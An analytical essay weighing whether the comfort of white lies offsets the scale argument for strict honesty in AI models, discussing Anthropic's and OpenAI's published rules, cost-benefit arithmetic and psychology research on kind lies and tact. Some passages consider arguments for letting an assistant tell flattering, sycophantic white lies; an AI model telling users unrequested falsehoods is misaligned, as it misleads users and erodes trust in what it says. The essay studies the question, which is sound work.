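# Do the Benefits of White Lies Offset the Scale Argument for Strict AI Honesty?

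## What are the scale argument and the symmetry objection?

A white lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes to spare or please the listener over something that seems minor. Most people tell a few and think little of it, but two of the largest AI developers, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), have published rules against white lies by their AI systems. One argument for such rules is the scale argument. A person tells a white lie to one friend, while an AI system with the same habit would tell it in millions of conversations, where small harms could add up to a large one. The symmetry objection is that the comfort these lies give would add up too.

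Suppose a user pastes in a poor poem, with forced rhymes and clichéd images, and asks whether it is good. An assistant that answers "It's lovely" tells a white lie. It could instead say that the line about the grandmother's hands is the most vivid and that the rest would benefit from more detail like it. This is honest tact, which means sparing someone's feelings by choice of emphasis, timing, wording or silence, without saying or implying anything the speaker believes is false. The assistant could also just say that the poem is bad. The case for the white lie depends a good deal on whether people compare it with the tactful reply or the blunt one.

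*White Lies*, a short page from Santa Clara University's ethics centre, describes such lies as usually well-intentioned and about trivial matters. Triviality is the less reliable part of that description, because the speaker has to judge it before the consequences are known. A user who shares a poem may want to read it aloud at a birthday party or may be about to pay a printer for five hundred copies, and an assistant often can't tell which.

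Honest tact is narrower than the "tactful omission" discussed in *Personal Artificial Intelligence Assistants (PAIAs) are coming to your smartphone*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The essay considers a young person who uploads a selfie and asks "am I pretty?". One option it discusses is tactful omission, which means withholding what may hurt while staying respectful, though it adds that "equivocation", or deliberately evasive language, may be the better word. An evasive answer that leaves the poet thinking the assistant admired the poem implies something false, so it isn't honest tact even if every sentence in it is true.

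Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It overlaps with white lies, but it is a tendency rather than a single statement, and it can occur without false statements. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes a case similar to the poem, in which a user asks for an opinion of a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room late at night. One reply only praises the vivid image. It need not contain anything false, but OpenAI rejects it because it omits that the haiku departs from the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. The reply OpenAI prefers is about as warm, but it includes this point and adds that a modern haiku may ignore the pattern.

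### The rules at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the character and values that the company tries to train into its models. The version posted as of June 2026 asks Claude to meet standards of honesty well above ordinary human ones. It acknowledges that many people think it is fine to say you love a gift you dislike, but says Claude should not tell even that sort of lie. Honesty is not one of the document's hard constraints, the short list of things Claude must never do, but Anthropic wants it to work almost like one.

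The rule allows Claude to keep an opinion to itself and to choose what to emphasise when it answers someone in distress, such as a bereaved pet owner. Claude may also say false things when the user has asked for them, because Anthropic counts only sincere assertions as lies. If a poet writes "tell me it's a masterpiece, I need cheering up", Claude can do so, since both know the praise isn't meant sincerely. So the dispute is about white lies that nobody requested and that people take for the assistant's real opinion.

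Some of Anthropic's reasons for honesty don't depend on scale. Anthropic writes that honesty is a central part of human ethics, and that practicing it includes refusing to deceive oneself. Other reasons depend on Claude's position. As AI systems become more capable and influential, people need to be able to trust what these systems tell them. And because Claude talks with so many people, it is in "an unusually repeated game". In game theory, a repeated game is one in which players meet again and again, so what a player does now affects how others treat that player later. A waiter at a corner café can't overcharge his regulars the way a waiter in a tourist trap can overcharge customers he will never see again. Claude is like the café waiter, with a very large number of regulars, and Anthropic worries that a lie that looks right in its own setting can still "severely compromise trust in Claude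 going forward".

OpenAI has a similar rule. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, it states that white lies told to make people feel better "are not allowed". Its example is a user who has cheated on his or her girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive it. The assistant may not reply that she surely will if the user is truly sorry, which OpenAI labels a lie told to reduce anxiety. Instead, the assistant should express sympathy, say that it can't predict her response, and offer to talk about how people rebuild trust. This is a strange example of a white lie, because the stakes are high. Ordinary pleasantries, such as a natural answer to "how are you?", remain acceptable. The rule is a default that users and developers can lift by explicit instruction, but not by hints.

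OpenAI's later wording is looser. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says the assistant should be polite but avoid white lies "that could amount to sycophancy" and work against the user's best interest. This may describe all white lies, in which case nothing has changed, or only the harmful ones, in which case a white lie about a birthday poem would be fine. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record revisions of the *Model Spec* in December 2025 and August 2026. The listed changes concern teenagers, unsupported premises and the model's account of its own limits, not white lies. The ban has therefore probably survived, though both lists end with unspecified minor edits that may have changed its wording.

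These are rules about intended behaviour, and both companies acknowledge that their models do not always meet them.

### Three versions of the scale argument

"Because of scale" can mean several things, and an objection to one of them may leave the others standing.

The simplest version of the scale argument is that small harms add up. A white lie about a poem does little harm. The poet misses a chance to improve, or sends the poem to a magazine and gets a curt rejection. Ten million such lies do considerable harm. Anthropic does not make this argument in its discussion of honesty. The closest it comes is remarking that the world will generally be better with more honesty in it.

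Anthropic argues that trust in a shared speaker is at stake. If a friend flatters your poems, you learn something about that friend and still trust your dentist. But the same AI assistant answers your questions about the poem and the mole on your arm, and everyone else's questions too. People who discover that it flatters poets have some reason to doubt what it says about moles. This damage is a policy-level effect, meaning that it comes from the speaker's general practice and people's knowledge of that practice, rather than from any single lie.

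The remaining version concerns influence over belief. Anthropic points out that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one individual doing so. Anthropic makes this point about opinions and independent thinking, not white lies, but it is easy to extend. Among human advisers, a frank teacher or a bored brother can offset a flattering friend, so their errors partly cancel. If most amateur poets consult one assistant and it praises them all, the errors run in the same direction, and poets can no longer use praise to tell which poems are good.

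Set out in steps, the adding-up version goes like this:

1. On average, a white lie does some small harm.
2. One person tells few white lies, so the harm they do altogether is small enough to excuse.
3. An AI system with the same practice would tell white lies in millions of conversations.
4. Harms add up across conversations, so the system's practice would do great harm.
5. A practice that does great harm calls for a stricter rule than a practice that does little.
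6. Therefore an AI system should follow a stricter rule about white lies than a person does.

### The symmetry objection

The objection accepts the first four steps and disputes the fifth, which counts harms and leaves out everything else. Its own steps are these:

1. On average, a white lie also gives some extra comfort, meaning comfort beyond what the best honest reply would have given.
2. Comforts add up across conversations just as harms do.
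3. Whether a practice is worth having depends on its benefits and its harms together.
4. If the average white lie does more good than harm, ten million of them do ten million times as much net good. If it does more harm than good, then telling it once was already a mistake.
5. Therefore repetition alone favours neither a stricter rule nor a laxer one.

A critic of strict honesty can object that distress also adds up, since an assistant that gives ten million poets a blunt verdict causes ten million small hurts. These hurts are real, but they support white lies only to the extent that even the best honest reply would hurt. Any hurt that a more tactful honest reply would have avoided is a reason for tact rather than for lying.

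Defenders of strict honesty can fairly reply that we excuse people's white lies partly because each person's total effect is too small to be worth a quarrel, even if it is slightly negative. A developer sets one policy for millions of conversations, so even a slight average loss is worth removing. This seems right, and it means that scale makes getting the policy right more important. But if the average white lie does slightly more good than harm, a strict rule at that scale gives up a large total of comfort. We still need to find out whether the average white lie does more good or more harm.

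Others will reject the objection's third step because they believe that lying wrongs the listener whatever its consequences, and that no amount of comfort makes up for that. But they already have a reason for strict honesty, which applies to humans and machines alike. They do not need the scale argument, and it would be odd for them to rely on it.

The objection needs more than arithmetic to answer the trust version, because the lies do their damage through the speaker's reputation, not in separate amounts that can each be weighed against the comfort a lie gives. To restore the symmetry, the objector has to find a benefit that also works through reputation, and the natural candidate is a reputation for kindness. An assistant known for white lies might gain benevolence-based trust, which is confidence that it means you well, while losing integrity-based trust, which is confidence that what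 it says is true. The objector must then add that the gain is about as large as the loss and worth as much to the user with the mole. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim, and nothing in the five steps above supports it.

The influence version also needs a further premise, and here the objector may be in a better position. He could try to show that comfort spread by one speaker does as much good across a society as correlated error does damage, which sounds hard. Or he could argue that white lies about gifts and birthday poems barely affect the beliefs that a society depends on. They also push each user towards what that user already hoped, whereas the danger Anthropic describes is that a system draws everyone towards its own opinions. This reply seems fairly strong for poems. It gets weaker as the subject gets more serious, and asking about a business plan is not very different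 from asking about a poem.

### The arithmetic

Let *N* be the number of white lies, *b* the average extra comfort that each gives, and *h* the average direct harm that each does to the person who hears it. Both are relative to the best honest reply, and both are in the same unit, whatever it may be. Then the total effect is

*N*(*b* − *h*).

Since *N* is positive, the total has the same sign as *b* − *h*. A larger *N* increases the size of the net benefit or harm but doesn't change which one it is.

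The value of *b* depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose "It's lovely" gives the poet 6 units of pleasure and the tactful reply gives 4. Then *b* is 2, not 6. Harm is also measured by comparing the two replies, so if the honest reply would have discouraged the poet from ever writing again, that loss counts as a harm of honesty.

The result can depend heavily on how often white lies cause harm. Suppose an assistant tells 10 million white lies, each worth 2 units of extra comfort, and 1 in 100 leads to a loss of 150 units, as when the poet pays for those five hundred copies and sells none. The average harm per lie is 150/100 = 1.5 units, so the total is 10 million × (2 − 1.5), a net gain of 5 million units. If 1 lie in 50 leads to that loss, the average harm is 3 units and the total is 10 million × (2 − 3), a net loss of 10 million units.

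| Chance of the 150-unit loss | *h* | *b* − *h* | Total for 100 lies | Total for 10 million lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.5 | +0.5 | +50 | +5 million |
| 1 in 75 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 50 | 3 | −1 | −100 | −10 million |

The break-even point is 1 in 75. A person who tells a hundred white lies would see one or two bad outcomes, probably without connecting either to the lie, and could not tell which row of the table describes her life. A developer can't tell either without evidence about what happens after the conversation ends. The developer doesn't need a precise count of conversations for this, because no usage figure for ChatGPT or Claude, however large, would change a sign in the table.

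### Where an asymmetry could enter

Under this formula, a defender of strict honesty would have to show, for instance, that *b* is smaller than it looks because honest tact already supplies most of the comfort, or that harm deserves more moral weight than comfort. In the favourable row of the table, cutting *b* from 2 to 1 turns a gain of 5 million into a loss of 5 million. As for moral weight, 100,000 people in the same row each lose 150 units so that 10 million people can each have 2, and not everyone will accept that the losses can simply be subtracted from the gains. If each unit of harm counts one and a half times, *h* becomes 2.25 and the total falls to −2.5 million.

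Both of these points could be correct without supporting the scale argument, because neither depends on *N*. If tact gives nearly as much comfort as a lie, people also have a reason to prefer tact, and if harms weigh more than comforts, they also do so when friends lie to each other. To use these points to justify a stricter rule for AI systems, one would have to show that the averages differ between AI systems and people. For instance, praise from an assistant might comfort less than praise from a friend, or an assistant, knowing less about the poet, might more often lie to someone who is about to act on the lie.

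In the remaining cases, *N* itself matters. Benefits could grow more slowly than the number of lies. Praise may comfort people very little once everybody knows that the assistant praises everything, so *b* could shrink as the practice spreads and people learn of it.

Harm could also grow faster than the number of lies, in which case the trust version would succeed. Suppose that, on top of the direct harm, lying does *cN*² units of damage to trust, with *c* equal to one ten-millionth, so that the total becomes *N*(*b* − *h*) − *cN*². In the favourable case, where *b* − *h* is 0.5, someone who tells 5,000 white lies in a lifetime does 2,500 units of net good before the damage to trust, which subtracts only 2.5. An assistant that tells 10 million does 5 million units of net good before the damage to trust, which subtracts 10 million. The total turns negative above 5 million lies, so scale makes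 the same white lie fine for a person and bad for a machine.

The square is only a convenient assumption. Any loss of trust that rises above half a unit per lie would have the same effect in this example. But the loss per lie need not rise at all. If users hear about the practice once, lower their trust in the assistant once and then carry on, the total loss is closer to a fixed amount, and further lies would reduce the average loss per lie.

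## How much good do white lies do?

The symmetry objection assumes that the average white lie gives the listener some extra comfort. The best support for this assumption is that people often lie to spare each other's feelings and onlookers tend to approve, which would be odd if such lies did nobody any good.

### How often people tell kind lies

Much of what we know about how often people lie comes from two diary studies. DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues (1996), in *Lying in Everyday Life*, asked 77 college students and 70 people from the local community to record, for a week, every conversation that lasted ten minutes or more and every lie they told. A lie meant any deliberate attempt to mislead someone, however small, except answering "fine" to a routine "How are you?". The students recorded about two lies a day, or roughly one in every three conversations, and the community members recorded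 about one a day, or roughly one in every five conversations.

Most of these lies were not white lies. The researchers sorted them by the reasons the diarists gave, and in both groups only about a quarter were told for somebody else's benefit. Self-serving lies made up 46% of the students' total and 57% of the community members'. Among the kinder lies, one diarist told a woman that her muffins were the best ever. Another told a woman in chemotherapy that she looked well, though she looked worse than a few weeks before, so as not to add to her worries. The lie about her health is kind but not obviously minor, and the same category includes a lie about the cost per square foot of something, told to make money for the company. A quarter is therefore only a rough estimate of the share that were white lies.

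Taken at face value, the diary data suggest that the average student told a kind lie about every second day and the average older adult about every fourth. At the older adults' rate, a person would tell about 5,000 kind lies in sixty years, which is also the lifetime figure assumed in the trust example above. But individuals differ a great deal. One diarist recorded 46 lies of all kinds in the week, while six of the 70 community members recorded none. Serota and colleagues (2021) describe a similar pattern in a later student sample, in which 5.8% of people told nearly a quarter of the lies.

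In *Everyday Lies in Close and Casual Relationships* (1998), DePaulo and Kashy used the same diaries to see who heard the kind lies, looking at lies told to one person at a time. Among the students, 30% of the lies told to friends were for someone else's benefit, compared with 14% of those told to acquaintances and strangers. Among the community members, the shares were 44% and 24%. This looks like good evidence for the objection, since people seem to save their kind lies for those they care about.

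It looks less good once we allow for how often people lied to each group. Multiplying the two averages gives a rough rate of kind lies:

| Who lied to whom | Lies per 100 conversations | Share told for someone else's benefit | Kind lies per 100 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students to friends | 27 | 30% | 8 |
| Students to acquaintances and strangers | 48 | 14% | 7 |
| Community members to friends | 22 | 44% | 10 |
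| Community members to acquaintances and strangers | 35 | 24% | 8 |
| Community members to spouses | 10 | 17% | 2 |

Friends heard about as many kind lies per conversation as strangers did. Kind lies made up a larger share of the lies friends heard mainly because people told friends fewer selfish ones. Husbands and wives, whom the diarists rated among the people closest to them, heard very few lies of either sort, although the 17% in the last row comes from only ten people. Unmarried partners heard about one lie in every three conversations, so being in a couple does not by itself make people honest. Still, if white lies were an important way of looking after someone, one would expect more of them in marriages.

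A more basic problem is that how often people tell white lies doesn't show whether those lies help the listener. The diarists told about twice as many selfish lies as kind ones, so if frequency showed benefit to the listener, selfish lies would seem more beneficial. The diarists also said they would tell more than 70% of their lies again, which suggests they thought the lies worth telling, but that figure includes the selfish ones.

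### What onlookers think of kind liars

The evidence is against the claim that people tell white lies out of cowardice and think badly of others who do the same. In *Are liars ethical?*, Levine and Schweitzer (2014) had people judge the sender in a small money game. The sender saw a number and reported it, truthfully or not, to a partner, who then had to pick a number based only on that report. If the partner picked correctly, the sender received $2 and the partner nothing. If the partner picked wrongly, the sender received $1.75 and the partner $1. So a sender who lied gave up 25 cents to get the partner a dollar.

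In the first study, 196 people each read about either a sender who had lied or one who had told the truth. On a seven-point scale of moral character, they gave the liar 5.03 on average and the truth-teller 4.30, even though they rated the liar lower for honesty (3.50, against 5.06 for the truth-teller).

The truth-teller in this comparison looks bad because they made an extra 25 cents at their partner's expense. In their second study, with 211 people, Levine and Schweitzer added a version of the game in which telling the truth was the generous choice. Averaged over both versions, honest senders now scored higher for moral character than liars (4.98 against 3.97). Kind liars still scored higher than selfish truth-tellers (4.80 against 4.31), but senders who helped their partner by telling the truth seemed more benevolent than those who helped by lying (5.64 against 4.97).

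The third study, with 269 people online, addressed the worry about greed. In half of the conditions the lie cost the sender nothing, so senders gained nothing by telling the truth. The ratings depended on whether the lie helped the partner, not on whether it cost the sender money. When the lie got the partner a dollar, liars scored 4.88 for moral character and truth-tellers 3.90. When it made no difference to the partner, liars scored 3.62 and truth-tellers 4.64.

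This is about the strongest evidence the objector has. It shows that many people think kindness can outweigh honesty, so a developer who bans all white lies is asking an assistant to follow a stricter morality than those people hold. But the ratings measure approval, and the second study gives a good reason not to treat approval as a measure of benefit. In that study, a computer sometimes replaced the sender's message with the opposite one, so some generous lies never reached the partner and did no good. Participants knew this and rated those senders no differently. They were judging the sender's intentions, whereas the *b* in the formula above depends on how much the lie benefits the person who hears it.

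The game also leaves out honest tact, because a sender who tells the truth cannot soften it, and the partner then gets nothing. It is like a version of the poem example in which even the tactful reply gives the poet no pleasure. Levine and Schweitzer took up a separate question in 2015, whether onlookers who approve of a kind liar would also trust one.

Economists have also studied how willing people are to lie for someone else's sake. In a paper also called *White Lies*, Erat and Gneezy (2012) distinguish altruistic white lies, which help the other person at the liar's expense, from Pareto white lies, which help both. Some participants would tell an altruistic lie that cost them a little and helped the other person a lot. Surprisingly, a large fraction were reluctant to tell even a Pareto lie, turning down money for themselves and a stranger to avoid saying something false.

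Most later experiments also found an aversion to Pareto white lies. The review *Are People Willing to Tell Pareto White Lies?* lists this result in studies that used die rolls, word puzzles, maths problems and sender-receiver games, though Lightle (2013) found no aversion. The findings on willingness therefore help both sides, because some people will pay to tell a helpful lie and others will pay to avoid telling one.

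None of these experiments measured how comforting a white lie is, because the benefit was a sum of money that the experimenter fixed in advance. Money keeps its value if the partner later finds out about the lie, but praise for a poem may not.

### Do white lies hold groups together?

Perhaps the main benefit of white lies is social ease, which we would miss by looking at one lie at a time. Iñiguez and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of deception in social networks*, explored this with an agent-based model, a computer simulation of many individuals who follow simple rules. These agents hold opinions, report them to one another truthfully or falsely, and form or lose ties. Selfish lies broke the network into fragments, while prosocial lies, the model's version of white lies, helped hold it together.

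How much we can learn from such a result depends on the rule for ties. Under a simple rule, a tie gets stronger when two agents state similar opinions and weaker when they state different ones. For example, if opinions run from −1 to 1, and Ann's is 0.8 and Ben's is −0.3, their honest statements differ by 1.1 and the tie weakens. If Ann tells a prosocial lie by claiming to share Ben's view, the difference is zero and the tie gets stronger. If she tells a selfish lie that puts her further from him, the tie weakens faster. When this is repeated over a whole network, feigned agreement keeps it connected and feigned disagreement breaks it up.

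A rule like this already assumes that prosocial lies preserve ties, so no simulation is needed to show it. A simulation can still show what is harder to work out by hand, such as how many selfish lies it takes to break up a network. But it cannot show that a real friendship survives better on false agreement than on honest disagreement, because that would require observing friends.

An assistant also has a different place in a social network from Ann's. Her lie preserves a tie between two members of a group, and if enough members do the same, the group stays connected. An assistant that praises a million poets preserves a million ties, but they are all between a poet and the assistant. The praise doesn't connect the poets to each other or improve their relationships with other people. The network argument is therefore the weakest part of the case for letting an assistant tell white lies,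 even if it is entirely right about people.

### Feeling less close

There is some evidence that lying makes people feel less close. The diarists rated conversations in which they lied as less pleasant and less intimate than those in which they didn't. On a nine-point scale, students rated the pleasantness of conversations with lies at 6.37 on average and the rest at 7.00, and the gap among community members was a little larger. But this could mean that awkward conversations lead people to lie. The ratings also cover all kinds of lies, not just white lies, and most of the lies were selfish.

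An experiment can separate cause from effect. In *Deception is associated with reduced social connection*, Sprigings, Brown and ten Brinke (2023) paired 416 strangers for text conversations of up to 25 minutes. They asked the partners to imagine that they might become roommates and gave them questions such as "What is your most treasured memory?". In each pair, the researchers picked one person to answer first and secretly told that person either to be completely honest or to lie throughout. They always told the other person to be honest.

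People in the pairs with a liar felt less close to their partners, by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. The gap was 0.33 on a second measure, in which participants chose between pictures of overlapping circles. Sprigings and colleagues attribute the effect on the liars to deceiver's distrust. People tend to assume that others behave as they do, so a liar suspects an honest partner of lying too, which makes it hard to feel close to them. Consistent with this, the liars rated their partners as less honest than the truth-tellers rated theirs, although both groups' partners were about equally honest.

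The lies in this experiment were not white lies. Inventing a treasured memory hides who a person is, but someone who praises a bad poem may be open about everything else. Few people also lie for 25 minutes without a break, which Sprigings and colleagues acknowledge when they call their manipulation "rather blunt". The experiment shows that a conversation made up of lies brings people less close than an honest one, but it doesn't show that a single kind lie has the same effect.

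The other two studies come closer to everyday life but cannot show cause and effect. In recordings of 388 video conversations between strangers, people who rated themselves as less trustworthy felt less close to their partners. In a survey of 399 people, those who said they told more "relational" lies, such as lies to spare someone's feelings, were lonelier, with a correlation of 0.30. This held after the researchers controlled for how many people each person was in regular contact with. But lonely people may tell more of these lies because they are anxious to be liked, and the survey data fit that explanation too.

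*On Deception and Social Connection*, a summary for general readers, goes further and suggests that even telling your partner you like their dress has consequences. That suggestion rests on the survey alone, and the older diaries hint at the opposite. Diarists with better same-sex friendships told fewer lies overall, but a larger share of their lies were for other people's benefit. So white lies may be a sign of loneliness in some people and of affection in others.

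### Which of these effects would carry over to a machine?

Part of the harm of a white lie falls on the person who tells it. The diarists felt a little more uncomfortable while lying than just before, and the discomfort had not gone away just afterwards. Sprigings and colleagues set out to measure another such harm, the liar's own loss of closeness. It would be a mistake to assume that an AI assistant suffers these harms without some reason to think that it can feel uncomfortable, or become lonely by distrusting its users. If such harms are a large part of what is wrong with white lies between friends, then a machine's white lies are less harmful than a person's, which would favour a laxer rule for AI systems.

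But the listeners in the experiment seem to have lost some closeness too. Sprigings and colleagues found no significant difference between the liars and the people they lied to, and their coefficients imply that closeness fell by about 0.40 points among the liars and about 0.32 among the listeners. The second figure is uncertain on its own, since the study was not mainly about listeners. Suspicion can hardly explain the listeners' drop, because only ten of the 209 who answered the question said they had ever thought their partner was lying. Perhaps invented answers are duller than true ones, or the liars were less warm because they were busy inventing. An assistant's praise might avoid both problems, or it might be generic in a way that people notice without suspecting a lie, and the experiment does not show which.

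If we leave out the harms to the liar, we should also leave out the benefits to the liar. Many white lies benefit the person who tells them. A guest who praises the muffins avoids an awkward silence and gets invited back. The diarists thought they would have felt slightly worse if they had told the truth, and this must be partly why people tell white lies. An assistant's white lie has to be justified by what it does for the user or for other people. This makes the human habit an even poorer guide to the value of a machine's white lies, because we don't know how often people would tell white lies if they gained nothing from them.

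### How large is the average benefit?

DePaulo and colleagues came closest to measuring the comfort itself. For every lie in the diaries, they asked the liar how the other person would have felt if told the truth, on a scale from 1 (much better) through 5 (no different) to 9 (much worse). The average was 5.84 among the students and 5.97 among the community members. So the liars thought that the truth would have hurt, but only by about a fifth to a quarter of the distance from "no different" to "much worse".

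For white lies this may be too low, because it averages over all lies, including selfish ones, which need not spare the listener anything. The average rating was higher between women, who told each other a larger share of kind lies, than between men. In the community sample, 42% of the lies that women told other women were for someone else's benefit, and the average rating for those pairs was 6.65. Between men the figures were 19% and 5.86. The students showed the same difference between the two kinds of pair, at a lower level. A rating for kind lies alone would therefore probably be higher than the overall average, though it is hard to say by how much.

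There are also reasons to think it is too high. The people who answered were the liars, who had an interest in believing they had spared someone pain. They were also comparing the lie with "the truth", and many of them presumably had a blunt version in mind. The lie should be compared with the best honest reply, which will usually hurt less. A 2018 experiment by Levine and Cohen, in which people spent several days being either honest or kind, bears more directly on that comparison.

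DePaulo and colleagues acknowledge the first of these problems, that the people who heard the lies might have seen them differently. But they warn against assuming that those people would have judged the lies more harshly. They suggest that many of us may prefer a kind lie even to a noncommittal silence. They add that their data do not show the effects of little lies as they accumulate over time, which is what the scale argument is about.

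White lies probably do give some comfort compared with the blunt truth. None of these studies measured how much more comfort they give than an honest and tactful reply, and the total over millions of conversations depends on that difference. In the earlier example, an extra comfort of 2 units put the break-even point at 1 bad outcome in 75. With 1 extra unit it would be 1 in 150, and with a fifth of a unit, 1 in 750. The diaries and the money games are compatible with any of these amounts.

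## How much of that comfort can honest tact provide?

Suppose the poet wants to read his poem at his grandmother's birthday party on Saturday. On Thursday he asks an assistant whether it is good, and the assistant judges most of it weak. The table gives four possible replies and their likely effects.

| Reply | What he feels | What he believes | What he can do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt truth: "No. The rhymes are forced and the images are clichés." | Hurt, perhaps ashamed | The poem is bad, and perhaps he has no talent, which the assistant didn't say | Give up or start again, without knowing what to keep |
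| Honest tact: "The line about her hands is the best, because it could only be about her. The rest is more general, and some rhymes sound forced. You have time to add a few details like the hands." | Some disappointment, some encouragement | One line works and the rest needs work | Revise it before Saturday |
| Declining to judge: "I'd rather not rate something so personal." | Puzzled or uneasy | Either the assistant never rates poems or this one is bad | Ask again, or ask someone else |
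| White lie: "It's lovely." | Pleased | The assistant thinks the poem is good | Read it as it is |

The white lie looks very kind compared with the blunt reply, because the poet feels pleased instead of hurt. The tactful reply would disappoint him a little more than the lie, but it would give him two days in which he could improve the poem. Two people could agree about every entry in the table and still disagree about the lie, because one compares it with the blunt reply in the first row and the other with the tactful reply in the second.

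The benefit of a white lie is its advantage over the best honest reply. The blunt truth is the right comparison only when no gentler reply is both honest and responsive to the question, and much of the dispute is about how often that happens.

It also depends on when he asks. Five minutes before the reading, advice about rhymes would only make him nervous. The best honest reply may then be "The line about her hands is my favourite", which gives him most of the pleasure of "It's lovely". But he may well hear it as praise for the whole poem.

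### What could replace the white lie?

In *Truthful AI*, written before ChatGPT existed, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that a contemporary AI system should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. They accept that this standard would rule out some beneficial falsehoods, and they count that as a real drawback.

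Some of these falsehoods, such as fiction and simplified school lessons, are useful even when the listener knows they are false, so a system can keep them by adding a caveat. But a caveat would destroy the benefit of a white lie, such as one told to a person who asks whether a haircut looks good. Evans and colleagues, who give this example, suggest three ways to limit this loss: refusing to comment, social norms against asking certain questions, and tightly controlled exceptions.

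Refusals and norms against asking work better for secrets than for haircuts. Evans and colleagues point out, in discussing privacy, that a refusal reveals nothing only if the system refuses consistently. An assistant that praises good haircuts and declines to discuss bad ones reveals its opinion of both. If it declines to discuss any haircut, it gives nobody comfort or useful advice. To illustrate norms, Evans and colleagues describe an employer who asks an employee's assistant about the employee's private life. A norm against such questions protects the employee, but someone who asks about his own haircut wants an answer. Only an exception to strict honesty would allow the false compliment, and the system would then have to know which compliments are safe.

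Honest tact isn't among the three remedies, but developers have since relied on it. OpenAI's preferred replies about the haiku and to the unfaithful partner are both examples. Anthropic considers it dishonest to placate someone with deliberately vague or noncommittal answers. Claude may openly decline to rate the poem, but may not call it "a very personal piece of work" in the hope that the poet will stop asking.

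Anthropic's own example of tact is a harder case than a poem. A pet has died of a preventable illness that nobody caught in time, and its owner asks whether they could have done something differently. Anthropic says Claude shouldn't necessarily reply that nothing could have been done. Claude could instead point out that hindsight gives a clarity the owner didn't have at the time, and that their grief shows how much they cared.

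Honest tact works fairly well here because the owner is asking two questions. One is whether earlier treatment would have saved the animal, and the honest answer is probably yes. The other is whether the owner is to blame for missing the illness, and the truth about that may be comforting. "Nothing could have been done" would probably comfort the owner more that night. But that comfort could vanish as soon as the owner read about the illness, and an owner who believed the lie might miss the same symptoms in their next pet.

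The tactful reply that the signs are clearer in hindsight is hardly true if the owner ignored obvious symptoms for weeks. The assistant would then have to find something else to say that was both true and kind, and there may not be much.

### Do people overestimate how much honesty hurts?

Levine and Cohen (2018), in *You can handle the truth*, studied what happens when people are more honest than usual. In the first part of their research, they randomly assigned people to be honest, kind or conscious of how they communicated in every conversation for three days, while others only imagined doing so. Honesty was more pleasant, brought people closer to others and damaged relationships less than people expected. Levine and Cohen found no similar gap between expectation and experience for kindness or for paying attention to one's communication.

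Two laboratory experiments then looked at conversations people tend to avoid with someone close to them, disclosing personal information in one and giving negative feedback in the other. The speakers expected worse reactions than they got. Dungan and Epley (2024), in *Surprisingly Good Talk*, found the same error when people confronted someone about a problem, whether the confrontation was recalled, imagined, simulated or real. They attribute the error partly to people's focus on what might go wrong.

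These results lower the best available estimate of how much comfort white lies give. If the diarists in the 1996 study made the same error as the people in these experiments, the truth would have hurt their listeners less than the diarists expected.

But the experiments compare the effects of honesty with what people expected, not with the effects of a white lie. Suppose a speaker expects honest criticism to reduce a friend's pleasure by 5 units, and the actual drop is only 2. The speaker greatly overestimated the harm, but a white lie would still have spared the friend those 2 units.

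According to Chicago Booth's *People can handle the truth (more than you think)*, a press release from Levine's university, the researchers defined honesty as speaking in accordance with one's own beliefs, thoughts and feelings. That definition leaves room for tact, and most participants presumably used some, so the experiments are probably better evidence about honest tact than about bluntness.

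The laboratory results are weaker evidence about chatbots. The criticism there came from someone close, and people usually know that a friend who criticizes them cares about them. A chatbot's user has less reason to think so. But criticism from a chatbot may be less humiliating, because nobody whose respect the user wants has seen the bad poem. It isn't obvious which difference matters more.

Honesty doesn't always help either, even between people. Le and Chopik (2025), in *Harnessing the benefits of honesty*, review research in which honest feedback strengthened relationships and helped people grow, especially when the speaker made it easy to receive. But they think that honesty can damage a relationship when it hurts someone unnecessarily, and that kind lies may then have value. Their examples are telling people that you don't like their gift or their cooking. These are typical occasions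 for white lies, but the honesty in both examples is blunt. A guest who dislikes the stew can still thank the cook for the effort, and often nobody will ask for more.

### What if silence gives the answer away?

A colleague about to give a big presentation in an ugly suit, with nothing else to wear, may ask how he looks. Chicago Booth's *Why we should teach people how to lie* describes research by Levine in which people were much more willing to accept a lie in this situation than if he had asked the day before, when he could still choose another suit. Saying nothing is a poor substitute for the lie, because the colleague knows that anyone who liked the suit would have said so. Levine suggests that silence might leave him walking around feeling anxious.

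Across seven experiments with 3,883 participants, *The surprising costs of silence* (Levine, Hart and colleagues, 2018) found that speakers often considered omitting information more ethical than telling a kind lie, while listeners often thought the opposite. Speakers gave more weight to how lying would burden them, such as with guilt, and listeners cared more about whether the lie would help or harm them.

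This should worry a developer who bans white lies and tells the assistant to keep quiet when the truth would hurt. The developer is in the speaker's position and may be protecting its own conscience or reputation at the user's expense. But the experiments compared lies with silence, and honest tact can offer more than silence. If the colleague knows his subject well, a friend can say, "You know this better than anyone in that room," which addresses his real worry without mentioning the suit.

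If he then asks, "Yes, but the suit?", there may be no gentle honest answer. A listener can defeat almost any tactful reply by repeating the question or asking for a yes or a no. The best honest reply is then close to the blunt truth, and a lie would give much more comfort. Some people ask twice because they want reassurance, although one could argue that someone who asks twice probably wants to know.

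Some people will be hurt by any hint of criticism. *I Like the Food You Made!* describes an experiment in which 455 people chose between telling a cook a kind lie and telling the "blatant truth". When the cook handled failure badly, 55% preferred the lie, compared with 38% when the cook handled it well. Since nobody could choose a tactful reply, the figures probably overstate how many people think such a cook needs a lie. But they suggest people consider the same lie more worthwhile when the listener is fragile.

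People seem to want honesty for themselves. Nautilus reports a study by Katarzyna Cantarero of SWPS University in Poland in which 70% of participants chose an honest evaluator over one who would lie to spare their feelings. But 30% did not, and people may choose differently when the bad news comes. Levine concludes in her dissertation, *Navigating the Tension Between Benevolence and Honesty*, that people frequently want to be deceived when it protects them from harm, including in their most fragile moments.

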